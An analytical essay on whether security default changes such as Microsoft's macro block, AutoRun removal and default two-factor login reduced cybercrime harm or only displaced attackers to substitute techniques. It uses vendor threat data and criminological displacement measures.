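Techniques usually spread by imitation. Proofpoint describes one or a few groups adopting a new technique and others using it within weeks or months. Some of the more sophisticated groups have the time and money to develop and test methods, and the rest can copy what works. Shortcut files fit this pattern, with at least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks starting to use them between February and June 2022.

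The well-known gangs followed others in using OneNote files. Proofpoint couldn't attribute the early campaigns to any group it tracked, according to My TechDecisions. CrowdStrike found that the early waves often carried common malware. The gangs behind Qakbot started using OneNote soon afterwards. Large gangs have more to lose from a failed campaign, so they may let smaller ones test an idea first.

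Criminal suppliers make it easier for attackers to copy techniques. CrowdStrike found criminals advertising programs that generate malicious OneNote files, so buyers didn't have to work out the technique themselves. In 2026 different attackers also combined ClickFix with the same off-the-shelf malware. Microsoft's *ACR Stealer two observed intrusion chains amid increased threat activity* (2026) describes two campaigns that began with ClickFix, then took different routes to install the same program, which steals passwords and other data and is reportedly sold as a service.

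Proofpoint's *Can't stop, won't stop* shows that even a very active group can be slow to change techniques. It traces the history of TA584, one of the most prominent gangs Proofpoint follows. In 2021 TA584 was sending victims to Excel files with macros. It also used archives containing scripts or shortcuts, and it kept using them until July 2025, long after shortcuts had peaked elsewhere. It then switched to ClickFix, about eight months after the surge Microsoft had noticed. During 2025 it became much faster at changing its emails and web pages, often replacing a campaign within hours or days, and it tripled its monthly campaigns between March and December.

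Because of these delays, a count of displaced attackers made a few weeks after a vendor blocks a feature will mostly capture the first groups to move and miss those that follow. Proofpoint's June 2022 figures came only four months after the VBA announcement, so they show the start of the move to substitutes but can't show its final size.

### Why links outlast disk images

The table shows when attackers used each substitute heavily. The dates are approximate because they come from several companies with different customers. Most of the techniques remained in use at a low level afterwards.

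| Substitute | When it rose | Who used it | What ended or limited it | Time in heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk images | Early 2022 | At least 15 groups | A Windows fix in November 2022, and email filters | About a year |
| Shortcuts | February 2022 | At least 10 groups | No single measure | Under a year for most groups; until July 2025 for TA584 |
| HTML smuggling | Late 2021, then mid-2022 | TA577 and others | Better detection on the victim's computer | About a year, in bursts |
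| OneNote files | January 2023 | Unidentified attackers, then the Qakbot gangs and Emotet | Probably filters or advance news of Microsoft's block | Three months |
| Links and PDFs | December 2022 | TA570, TA577 and many others | Nothing so far | Still in use in 2026 |
| Old Office flaws | Early 2023 | Users of cheap malware | Updates, where people install them | At least several months of 2023 |
| ClickFix | November 2024 | Criminals and state-backed hackers | Nothing so far | About two years, and continuing |

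IBM X-Force gives the main reason for the differences. Companies can't block every email with a link or a PDF, because they rely on them for ordinary business. Suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious disk images and 1,000 malicious PDFs a month, along with 10 legitimate disk images and 100,000 legitimate PDFs. Blocking either file type would stop 1,000 attacks, but blocking disk images would inconvenience only about ten people, while blocking PDFs would severely disrupt the company's work. The company therefore has to judge each PDF separately, and attackers can make that harder by encrypting the file and putting the password in the email.

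Macros fall between these extremes. Finance departments needed them, but hardly anyone needed to run one from a stranger's email, so Microsoft could block that case and leave most legitimate use alone. If the same reasoning holds for other features, attackers who lose a rarely used one will tend to move to common ones that a vendor can't just switch off. The move from disk images and OneNote files to links and PDFs fits that prediction.

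How common a format is only partly explains whether attackers use it. The Equation Editor flaw remained useful to them for years because some people never install updates. SVG image files fell from 23% of the malicious attachments that Microsoft detected in July 2025 to around 7% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft connects this drop to the decline of Tycoon2FA, a service that sold ready-made phishing attacks and often used SVG files. After Microsoft led an operation against the service in March 2026, phishing linked to it fell to 8% of its earlier volume.

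ClickFix has lasted even though it abuses a feature that most office workers rarely use. Administrators often type commands into Windows, but an accountant may never need to. In that respect ClickFix is more like macros than like links, and a stricter default might work against it. In 2025 Microsoft advised customers to train users, log the commands that run on each computer, and limit what scripts can do. This leaves the work to customers, and few without a security department will do it.

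## Did total harm fall, or only change shape?

After Microsoft announced the macro block, criminals ran far fewer campaigns with macros and far more with disk images and shortcuts. Whether their targets were better off depends on how many campaigns disappeared, how many replaced them, and how much damage each kind did. Proofpoint's counts allow a rough comparison of the numbers. Comparing the damage would require data on break-ins and ransoms, and nobody collected that data to study macros.

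### The displacement ratio

Let F be the amount of misuse through the gated feature and S the amount through substitutes, with 0 marking the period before the gate and 1 the period after it. Then:

- Gross fall = F0 − F1
- Displacement ratio = (S1 − S0) ÷ (F0 − F1)
- Net change = (F1 + S1) − (F0 + S0)

If the ratio is 0, misuse through the substitutes didn't change. If it is 1, that misuse grew by as much as misuse of the feature fell, so total misuse stayed the same. If it is above 1, total misuse rose. The ratio is negative when misuse through the substitutes fell too.

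Computer Weekly published approximate monthly counts from Proofpoint, which give this result:

| Campaigns per month | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBA macros (F) | 70 | 21 | −49 |
| Containers and shortcuts (S) | 70 | 200 | +130 |
| Total | 140 | 221 | +81 |

"Containers" here means disk images and archives. Computer Weekly gives the figures 70 and 200 for containers alone, but they match the nearly 175% rise that Proofpoint reported for containers and shortcuts together, so adding shortcuts would probably count them twice.

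The displacement ratio is 130 ÷ 49, meaning about 2.7 new campaigns appeared for every macro campaign that went away. The total rose by 58%. On these numbers, the block did not reduce malicious email activity overall.

### Why 2.7 doesn't mean more harm

The calculation leaves out Excel 4.0 (XL4) macros, which were almost as common as VBA macros in 2021. If there were 65 XL4 campaigns in October 2021, the two kinds of macro campaign would have totaled 135. The 66% fall that Proofpoint found for the two combined would then mean 89 fewer campaigns, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5. Lowering it to 1 would require about 127 XL4 campaigns that month, more than twice the monthly average for the year.

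The categories also overlap, because some containers held macro documents. If 20 of the June container campaigns did, moving them to the macro row would leave the total at 221 but shrink the gross fall to 29, raising the ratio to 3.8. The ratio is therefore sensitive to how analysts sort campaigns. If Proofpoint counted a campaign with two kinds of attachment in both rows, the total is also too high.

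Containers and shortcuts might have become more popular even without the block, so some of their growth may not be displacement. But for the true ratio to be below 1, they would have had to reach more than 151 campaigns a month without the block, more than doubling in eight months. Proofpoint's counts don't go back far enough to show whether they were already growing that fast.

The last problem is that campaigns differ in how many people they hurt. A gang that tries six methods in a month may generate more campaigns than one that sends the same macro document every day, without infecting more people. Suppose the average container or shortcut campaign did h times as much damage as the average macro campaign. Total damage then changed by 130h − 49, so it fell if h was below about 0.38, even though the number of campaigns rose by more than half. Nobody has published an estimate of h.

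Criminologists face a similar problem when they add up burglaries and assaults. In *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, Wheeler (2020) adapted a test for displacement to weight each crime by its seriousness. He warned that weighting affects the uncertainty as well as the total. Ten fewer crimes with a weight of 10 and 25 fewer with a weight of 4 both reduce harm by 100, but the two results have different variances. This matters for cybercrime because one large ransomware attack can do more damage than thousands of ordinary infections, so a few cases can sharply change a harm-weighted total.

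### Break-ins that started with phishing

If the macro block reduced harm, the effect might show up in the share of break-ins that began with phishing, meaning a deceptive message. Among intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that share rose at first, from 12% in 2021 to 22% in 2022 (*M-Trends 2023*, 2023). But Mandiant's caseload also changed, with government bodies going from 9% of its investigations to 25%, and the previous edition of the report covered 15 months instead of 12.

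Phishing's share then fell in three separate sets of cases. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2024* (2024) shows a drop from 41% of incidents in 2022 to 30% in 2023. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team at security company Palo Alto Networks, saw it fall from a third to 17%. Mandiant saw a smaller drop that year, and its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) shows the decline continuing.

| Share of break-ins | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
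|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, Mandiant | 12% | 22% | 17% | 14% | 6% (email only) |
| Phishing, IBM | – | 41% | 30% | – | – |
| Phishing, Unit 42 | – | 33% | 17% | – | – |
| Stolen credentials, IBM | – | 16% | 30% | – | Just under a third |
| Stolen credentials, Unit 42 | About 4% | 13% | 21% | – | – |

The timing fits the macro block, since 2023 was the first full year in which nearly all the affected versions of Office had it. But phishing also includes password-stealing messages, which never needed macros. Phishing's share may also have fallen because other kinds of attack grew. The share of Unit 42's cases that began with a software flaw rose from 28% to 39% over the same year, and IBM describes 2023 as a year of mass attacks on file-transfer programs such as MOVEit.

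Mandiant's 6% figure for 2025 overstates the decline in phishing, because that year Mandiant counted phishing by phone separately from email phishing, and phone calls accounted for another 11%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, shows phishing steady at 16% for two years.

### Stolen credentials

Attackers who can't get malware past an email filter may log in with someone's real password instead. IBM found that attacks using stolen credentials rose by 71% in 2023, while phishing fell by 44%. For every 100 incidents in 2022, that would mean about 18 fewer by phishing and 11 more with stolen credentials, a displacement ratio of about 0.6. This estimate is rough, because IBM also gives the two methods equal shares in 2023, which doesn't quite fit those percentages. There is also no evidence that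 the same attackers were behind both changes. IBM attributes the fall in phishing both to better defences and to attackers switching to stolen credentials.

Stolen passwords often come from infostealers, malware that copies the passwords saved on a computer. IBM saw infostealer activity rise by 266% in 2023. Henderson (2024), in *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2024 reveals stolen credentials as top risk*, points out that employees also log in to work accounts from personal devices, which their employers can't monitor. A break-in that an investigator records as "stolen credentials" may therefore have begun months earlier with a malicious email or a ClickFix page on an employee's home laptop. In that case, the delivery of malware has moved to an earlier step that the investigator doesn't see.

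The rise in credential theft was uneven. Mandiant's share for credential theft rose from 10% in 2023, according to Google Cloud, to 16% in 2024, then fell to 9% in 2025. In Verizon's latest data, 13% of breaches began with credentials, but 39% involved them at some point, according to Passwork, a password-management company.

By 2025 attackers most often got in through software flaws, which accounted for 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, 32% of intrusions in Mandiant's and 40% of incidents in IBM's (2026). This is probably not displacement from macros, because IBM connects the recent increase to missing login checks and to AI tools that help attackers find flaws, and exploiting a server takes different skills from tricking someone with a fake invoice.

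### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Several of the gangs that used macros sold access to ransomware groups, so a large fall in total harm should appear in ransomware figures. IBM handled 11.5% fewer ransomware cases in 2023, but the websites where gangs name their victims showed ransomware increasing worldwide. IBM says its clients got better at catching the early stages, including Qakbot infections, before anyone deployed ransomware. If so, IBM's clients were better protected than most, and their experience isn't representative.

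More recent counts mostly go up:

- Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches in its 2026 report, up from 44% the year before.
- IBM counted 49% more active ransomware and extortion groups in 2025 than in 2024, but only about 12% more publicly disclosed victims.
- Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50% in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026).

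The number of victims gangs claim is a poor measure of attacks, because their websites mainly name victims who refuse to pay. Half of the victims in Verizon's data refused in 2022, according to DomainTools, and 69% refused in the latest edition. If gangs named everyone who refused, the same number of attacks would produce 38% more names than in 2022.

Payments have been flatter. Recorded Future (2023) attributed a fall between 2021 and 2022 to government advice against paying and to stricter insurers, although the fall would also fit the macro block. Chainalysis's first estimates rose about 1%, from $813 million for 2024 to $820 million for 2025. It has since raised the 2024 figure to $892 million and expects to revise 2025 upwards as well, so the 8% fall between the current figures is unreliable. Total payments also depend on whether victims agree to pay, which has nothing to do with how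 the attacker got in. The trend in the typical payment is also unclear, because the median more than quadrupled in Chainalysis's data for 2025 but fell slightly in Verizon's.

Data on how ransomware groups get in is more informative. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, 30% began with access that another group had already gained, 27% with software flaws, 20% with guessed passwords, 10% with stolen credentials and 10% with compromised websites. Everything else, including email phishing, made up the remaining 3%. Some of the access gained from other groups may have started with an email, though Mandiant says the first group most often got in through compromised websites. Ransomware no longer depends on emailed documents, so blocking macros did not stop it, though there might have been more of it if macros had stayed easy to use.

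### Do displaced attackers pay more and get caught more often?

Supporters of default blocks can accept all this and still argue that the block did good. Criminals chose macros because they were easy to use and reliable, so whatever they used next was presumably worse for them. Even if every attacker switched, each attack would be harder to mount, fail more often and give defenders more chances to notice it. In the formula, the displacement ratio might be above 1 while h is well below 1.

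The claim about costs is plausible for 2022 and 2023. Proofpoint saw attackers constantly testing new methods, which takes time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation on the Rise as Attackers Ditch Phishing* reports a related point from Mandiant's staff, that attackers who move from phishing to exploiting software flaws need more skill than mass emailing requires.

However, the average price that criminals paid for access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime-prevention firm, reported by The Record. The price should have risen if break-ins had stayed more expensive. Chainalysis found that brokers' total income stayed at about $14 million a year. Together, these figures suggest that brokers now sell roughly three times as many break-ins for the same money.

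Prices are an imperfect test. Darkweb IQ describes a glut of cheap access that is hard to use, so the average price may have fallen because quality did. Buyers might also offer less now that fewer victims pay. The price series starts in 2023, so it would not show a jump in costs just after the block. At most, it can rule out a large and lasting increase in the cost of getting into a company.

The evidence that attackers get caught more often is weaker. Mandiant records whether victims discovered a break-in themselves or heard about it from someone else, such as the police or the attacker. It also records dwell time, the number of days between the break-in and its discovery.

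| Mandiant investigations | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim discovered the break-in | 53% | 37% | 46% | 43% | 52% |
| Median dwell time | 21 days | 16 days | 10 days | 11 days | 14 days |

Victims were no better at discovering break-ins in 2025 than in 2021, and they were noticeably worse in the year of the block. Dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, fell, but it had been falling since 2011, when the median was 416 days. A short dwell time can also mean that a ransomware gang announced itself quickly. Mandiant attributes the 2025 increase in dwell time largely to spies and to North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities, and neither group has much to do with macros.

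At least one substitute seems harder to catch than macros were. An attacker who logs in with a real password looks like an employee, and IBM found that major incidents of this kind needed a far more complex response than the average incident. But incident responders rarely see attacks that an email filter or antivirus program stopped at the start. If longer attack chains fail more often, there would be fewer break-ins, but Mandiant's percentages couldn't show the drop.

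The block probably reduced harm for a year or two compared with what would have happened otherwise, because gangs had to spend time on methods that often didn't last. None of the outcome data show a lasting reduction in harm that can be traced to the block.

### What criminologists have found about displacement

Police have argued about displacement for much longer than software companies have. If officers clear drug dealers off one corner, do the dealers just move to the next? Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to answer this. It uses three areas: the one where police acted (R), a nearby buffer where crime might move (D), and a control area that neither change should affect (C). With b for before and a for after, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for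 the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

The denominator measures whether crime fell in the target area relative to the control, and the numerator does the same for the buffer. When the intervention worked, a WDQ between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved to the buffer, but less than the intervention prevented. A WDQ below −1 means that more crime moved than the intervention prevented. A positive WDQ means that crime fell in the buffer as well, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

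If the control doesn't change, the WDQ is the displacement ratio with a minus sign, or −2.7 for the macro figures. But if the control were an unrelated kind of malicious email that grew from 100 campaigns a month to 150 over the same period, the WDQ for macros would be (200/150 − 70/100) ÷ (21/150 − 70/100), or about −1.1. If the control had grown by 58%, total campaigns would have grown no faster than the control. A suitable control is hard to find because macro gangs could have switched to most other kinds of email attack.

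Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. They concluded that displacement was the exception and, when it occurred, was smaller on average than the gain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that evaluators checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of the checks. They found diffusion of benefits (a drop in crime that the project hadn't targeted) in 27%. The 26% is a share of checks, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the crime moved.

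The switch from macros to disk images most closely resembles tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by a different method. Evaluators found tactical displacement in 11 of 49 checks (22%) and diffusion in six. That is encouraging, but 49 checks is a small number, and the claim that gains exceed displacement comes from a comparison of only 13 studies, all about crime moving from place to place.

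Displacement is also probably more common among email gangs. According to the Center's guide, it is more likely when offenders are career criminals, when they want money, and when a familiar alternative is close at hand. All three conditions apply to a gang like TA570, which already had the email lists, the malware and the buyers, and only needed a different attachment. A casual shoplifter usually won't drive to another town because the local supermarket is better guarded, but a gang can try a new file type the same afternoon, or buy a program that makes the files. Check Point's penny-pinching spammer is more like the shoplifter, and so less likely to switch.

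Some of the guide's cases support gates. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, fraud fell sharply and researchers found no sign of it moving to a range of other crimes. Tighter security reduced robberies and other crime at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles, with no evidence of a shift to bank robbery. But the guide also warns that offenders can move to places or crimes where nobody is collecting data. Proofpoint's email counts have this gap, because a criminal who switches from sending attachments to buying passwords no longer appears in them.

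### Study designs that could isolate the effect

The simplest improvement would be to choose which substitute methods to track before the feature is blocked. Analysts who choose afterwards will naturally pick the methods that grew, which inflates the displacement ratio. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends looking for displacement only where there is a reason to expect it. If Proofpoint had drawn up a list in early 2022, it would have included Excel add-ins, which stayed uncommon, and might well have missed OneNote. Analysts should therefore also report total infections by any method.

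In a staggered rollout, some customers get the gate earlier than others, as happened with the macro block across Microsoft's update channels. Suppose infections from macros fell from 10 to 2 per 10,000 computers on the early channel and from 10 to 6 on the late one. The early channel's additional fall of 4 per 10,000 would be an estimate of how much the block directly protected its users. Companies choose their own channel, so a vendor would get a fairer comparison by assigning the dates at random.

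But this design can't measure displacement if attackers send the same emails to everyone. When a gang gives up macros because most of its targets have the block, customers without the block stop receiving them too, which may be why macro infections fell on the late channel in the example. Both groups then receive the same disk images, and the comparison shows no displacement even if every attacker has switched. To measure displacement, the vendor would have to stagger the rollout across groups that attackers treat separately, such as countries with different languages. Even then, a gang might switch to targets in another country.

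An off-on-off comparison switches the gate on and later off again. If misuse falls each time the gate goes on and rises each time it goes off, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The July 2022 pause was too short for this test, but Microsoft's reversals over App Installer, a Windows tool for installing programs, come closer. The comparison can also mislead, because attackers who have already built a substitute may not return when the gate is switched off, which would make the gate look ineffective. Removing a working protection also exposes customers to harm, so a vendor can hardly do it just for research.

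With several years of monthly data, researchers could instead forecast how much misuse would have occurred without the gate and compare that with what happened. For macros, the forecast should start at the date of the announcement and would need a control series to account for general growth in cybercrime.

The most direct way to tell whether total harm fell would be to follow the attackers. Proofpoint tracks dozens of groups by name and could report how many of those using macros in 2021 had stopped, switched or carried on two years later, and how many messages each sent. Researchers did something similar after police cracked down on a street prostitution market in London. They found that many of the women had worked there because it was easy money and gave it up when it became harder. A count of macro gangs could miss people who changed names or left email, but unlike totals of attachments,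 it would separate those who quit from those who moved.

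## What happened when other risky features were switched off?

The macro block nearly ended macro abuse in criminal email, but nobody can trace a lasting fall in break-ins or ransomware to it. Either result might be specific to macros. Vendors have changed the defaults on other risky features, and Microsoft published better data on one of them, AutoRun, than exist for macros.

### AutoRun on USB drives

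AutoRun was a Windows feature that ran a program from a disc or USB drive as soon as someone inserted it, without asking first. Worms, malware that copies itself between computers, used AutoRun to spread. An infected computer copied the worm onto any USB drive connected to it, and the drive then infected the next computer. Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, attributed 43% of the infections they analyzed to AutoRun on USB and network drives. This share is rough because most of these worms could spread in several ways, and the analysis divided each worm's infections equally among them.

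Windows 7 came with AutoRun off for everything except CDs and DVDs. In November 2009 Microsoft offered the same change for older versions as an optional download, and in February 2011 it began installing the change automatically. More than 500 million computers received it that year. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explained that Microsoft left AutoRun on for discs because it had seen no malware using them. Customers could download a tool to restore the old behaviour.

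Microsoft measured the effect of the AutoRun update with its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which scans over 600 million computers a month and counts actual infections rather than blocked attempts. eWeek's *Autorun Malware Declined Since Update* (2011) reports the declines by Windows version. Faulhaber and colleagues add figures for Rimecud, one of the worms that used AutoRun most.

| Windows version | Fall in malware that abuses AutoRun, January to May 2011 | Change in Rimecud infections per 1,000 computers scanned |
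|---|---|---|
| XP, Service Pack 3 | 62% | −2.7 |
| Vista, Service Pack 1 | 68% | −1.3 |
| Vista, Service Pack 2 | 82% | −2.2 |
| Windows 7, already protected | – | −0.1 |

The Windows 7 row is a comparison group, which the macro data lack. If Rimecud had been declining for some other reason, it should have declined on Windows 7 too, though it may have had little room to fall there because AutoRun had never worked from USB drives on that system. Other baselines give similar results. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) compares May 2011 with the 2010 average and reports 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP and 74% fewer on Vista. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports that infections fell from about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011.

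That June 2010 peak came seven months after Microsoft released the update as an optional download. The update did little for Windows users as a whole while they had to find it themselves.

Worms are also unusually vulnerable to a default like this. Suppose each infected computer infects 1.5 others through USB drives, and an update then protects 60% of the computers those drives reach. Each infection then leads to 0.6 more, so the outbreak shrinks, and even people without the update encounter fewer infected drives. A worm already in circulation also can't change its method, while a gang sending emails can attach a different file the next day.

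Worm writers did look for substitutes. Faulhaber and colleagues found a sharp rise in the second quarter of 2011 in attacks on a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, and several of the families behind these attacks already abused AutoRun. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in August 2010, so the attacks worked only on computers without that update. The rise is also exaggerated, because each computer reported the attack eight times on average.

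Total infections are a better test of displacement. After the update, the overall infection rate fell on XP and Vista, even though several other viruses and worms became more common there. The overall rate rose on Windows 7, which did not benefit from the update. So on the older systems, other infections rose by less than AutoRun infections fell, at least for the first few months. No comparable figure exists for macros.

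Infected USB drives stayed in circulation for much longer. Microsoft's antivirus products detected its generic AutoRun worm about 3.7 million times in each of the first two quarters of 2011, with a fall of only 1% from the first to the second, although The Register reported a clearer drop in infection attempts. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ESET’s latest ThreatSense Report shows that business still doesn’t patch*, David Harley of ESET said that AutoRun malware and Conficker, a worm that could also spread through AutoRun, were still the company's two most common detections, and he blamed computers without updates. Detections may also have stayed high partly because antivirus programs report an infected drive even when the computer would not have run the malware automatically.

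USB worms were still spreading a decade later. Microsoft's *Raspberry Robin worm part of larger ecosystem facilitating pre-ransomware activity* (2022) describes one that spread when people clicked a shortcut disguised as a folder on a USB drive. Some earlier drives in the same outbreak used AutoRun, and Microsoft notes that many organizations had turned the feature back on through old policies. Nearly 3,000 devices had alerts in 30 days, far fewer than in the 2011 counts. But some of these infections led to ransomware, so the harm probably fell by less than the number of infections did.

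### The App Installer link

App Installer is a Windows program that installs apps in a format called MSIX. Web pages could link directly to it, so visitors could click Install without first downloading a file. In *Disabling the MSIX ms-appinstaller protocol handler*, Hartono (2022) announced in February that Microsoft had turned off this feature because attackers could trick people into installing the wrong package. Hartono called the feature "critical for many enterprise organizations" and promised to restore it. SC Media reported that criminals had used it to deliver Emotet malware and that Microsoft turned it back on several months after disabling it.

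By mid-November 2023 criminals were using the link again. Microsoft's *Financially motivated threat actors misusing App Installer* (2023) names four groups. Some bought search advertisements that led to fake download pages for programs such as Zoom, and one sent links through Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Microsoft thinks they chose the link because it avoided SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation check, and the browser's warnings about downloaded programs. In late December Microsoft (2023) announced that it had turned the link off again. People now have to download the package before installing it, so their antivirus software can scan it first.

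Neither announcement gives attack counts from before or after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. The sequence is still informative because abuse returned after Microsoft reopened the feature, though not immediately. Windows updates from October 2022 to March 2023 included a vulnerable version of App Installer, so at least eight months passed before the wave that Microsoft described. Macro malware took even longer to return after Office 2007 loosened its default. A vendor therefore can't conclude much from six months without abuse after reopening a feature.

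The second switch-off probably caused a lot of displacement. Two of the four groups usually distributed ordinary Windows installers, and both also supplied malicious installers and fake web pages to other criminals. They could put a different file on the same fake Zoom page. A third group usually sent archives containing shortcuts. The groups' victims would now see warnings that the link used to avoid, and some would presumably stop, but the groups didn't need to learn anything new.

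According to Microsoft's *Distribution feature status*, last reviewed in April 2026, the link remains off by default on consumer devices, and administrators can restore it for their organizations. Microsoft's 2023 announcement says to do this by setting a policy called EnableMSAppInstallerProtocol to Disabled, but the later page says Enabled, so an administrator could easily choose the wrong setting. In 2024, Microsoft added more checks for places where the link works. Microsoft's *App Installer Security Features* shows that if SmartScreen blocks an app as unsafe, the user can still press Continue, so the block offers little protection to someone who thinks they are installing Zoom.

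### Browser plug-ins and exploit kits

Plug-ins are add-on programs that let a browser run content such as Flash games and Java applets (small programs embedded in web pages). Criminals attacked plug-ins with exploit kits, packages of attack code that run on a web server. According to Computerworld, a kit checks which browser and plug-ins a visitor has and then attacks that software. The visitor often doesn't have to click anything.

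Java was restricted first. From January 2014 it required applets to carry a digital signature, and later that year Internet Explorer began blocking out-of-date plug-ins. Microsoft's next browser, Edge, didn't support Java, and Lemos (2016) reported that Oracle, which makes Java, had decided to drop the plug-in. In some quarters of 2014, Java applets made up almost half of the malicious objects Microsoft detected on web pages. By the end of 2015, it detected a negligible number of them (Microsoft, 2016).

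Over the four quarters to late 2015, Flash made up between 93.3% and 99.2% of those objects. Some attackers may have moved from Java to Flash, but the shares alone are not proof of that. If Microsoft had detected 50 Java objects, 47 Flash objects and 3 others, and the Java objects had then disappeared, Flash's share would have risen from 47% to 94% with no additional attacks.

Exploit kit activity then fell by 94% between January and May 2016, according to Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?*, and was still at roughly 10% of its early-2016 level a year later. The end of Flash can't explain this drop, because Adobe didn't announce until July 2017 that it would end support for Flash in late 2020. Chromium Blog's *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (2017) said that Chrome would increasingly ask permission before running Flash until it removed the plug-in at the end of 2020.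 Krebs on Security (2017) reported that Edge was already asking on most sites, though only on the first visit. These prompts may have helped keep exploit kit activity low afterwards.

Proofpoint gives several reasons for the collapse, including the arrest of people connected to Angler, the most popular kit. Russian police had also detained 12 people over the Blackhole kit at the end of 2013. Computerworld reported far fewer kits the following year, but by 2015 activity had reached a new peak. After the Angler arrests, though, rival kits grew only moderately. Proofpoint thinks this was because there were few new flaws to exploit, as software companies fixed them faster and websites abandoned plug-ins. By May 2017, a year had passed since the last fix for a flaw used in a kit, so virtually any computer with up-to-date software was safe from commercial kits.

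Flash could eventually disappear because people had mostly stopped needing it. The share of daily desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash fell from over 80% to 17% in the three years to July 2017, as websites switched to technology built into the browser. If Chrome had removed Flash in 2014, most of those users would have run into a broken site every day.

Proofpoint saw attackers replace exploit kits by putting more effort into deceiving people by email, on social media and on phones. Many emailed lures at the time carried macros, so some of the macro abuse that Microsoft blocked in 2022 may have come from attackers switching from exploit kits. That switch can't have started the macro abuse, though, because macros had already returned in 2014, when kits were still flourishing.

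### Second-factor login switched on by default

A second factor is an extra proof of identity at login, such as a code or a tap on a phone. Turning it on by default has a similar effect to turning a risky feature off, because attackers can no longer log in with a stolen password alone.

Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, notes that under 2% of monthly users had a second login factor when Microsoft first offered one to all its business customers. In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults, a set of basic protections including a second factor, for newly created organizations. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that more than 30 million organizations had these defaults and experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. Administrators can opt out, but most organizations left the defaults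 on.

Google began automatically enrolling people in two-step verification (2SV) in 2021. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported over 150 million enrolments and a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among those users. That wording suggests a comparison with the same people before enrolment, but 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing them with people who weren't enrolled. Google didn't disclose the number of compromised accounts, according to Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half*.

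Microsoft's 80% compares protected organizations with customers overall, so it isn't a before-and-after figure either. The protected organizations were mostly new, and new organizations may attract fewer attacks or have fewer old passwords in criminals' hands. On the other hand, customers overall include the protected ones, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. If half of all organizations had the defaults, 80% less compromise than the overall rate would mean 89% less than in the unprotected half.

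These results are lower than the figure usually quoted for second factors. Microsoft said in an earlier post that second factors could stop more than 99.9% of compromises of organizations' accounts, and Weinert writes that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts don't have one. The second statistic is less impressive than it sounds when few people use a second factor. If 2% of users had one, 98% of hacked accounts would lack one even if it did nothing. If those 2% made up 0.1% of hacked accounts, their risk would be about 95% lower than everyone else's. That is an excellent result, but it leaves 50 times as much risk as a 99.9% reduction would.

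The main substitute is session theft. After someone logs in, the website gives their browser a token that keeps them logged in. A thief who copies the token can use the account without the password or the second factor. Tycoon2FA, the phishing service that Microsoft disrupted in March 2026, sold fake sign-in pages that relayed the victim's details to the real site and captured the session token. Infostealers copy both tokens and passwords, so the rise in infostealer activity that IBM saw in 2023 doesn't show how much session theft increased.

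An account taken over by session theft is still a compromised account, so Google's and Microsoft's figures should already reflect some displacement. But both sets of figures date from the first half of 2022, and neither company says how many of the remaining compromises involved stolen sessions. The figures also wouldn't show criminals moving to people who had no second factor.

### Which conditions went with a large and lasting fall?

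The table adds the macro block for comparison. Its percentages measure different things, so they can't rank the cases.

| Default change | Reported effect | Main substitutes | How a deceived user can still let the attacker in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun off for USB drives | 62–82% fewer infections by malware that abuses it | Flaws in computers without updates; disguised shortcuts | By clicking a shortcut on the drive |
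| App Installer link off | No figures | Ordinary installers on the same fake pages | By downloading and opening the file |
| Java restricted, then dropped | From almost half of malicious web objects to almost none | Possibly Flash | Not through Java, once the browser drops it |
| Flash restricted, then removed | Exploit kits had already fallen by about 90% | Deceptive emails and messages | By allowing Flash, until its removal |
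| Second factor on | 50% fewer compromised accounts (Google); 80% less compromise than average (Microsoft) | Session theft | By signing in on a fake page |
| Macros from the internet blocked | About 66% fewer campaigns, then almost none | Disk images, shortcuts, links and later ClickFix | By changing the file's properties |

No condition is proven, because there are so few cases and vendors choose which results to publish. Automatic delivery has the best support, because AutoRun and second factors let us compare the same protection as an option and as a default. AutoRun infections peaked while the update was optional and fell by more than half within months after it became automatic. Under 2% of Microsoft's business users had a second factor when it was optional, but most of the organizations that were given it by default kept it.

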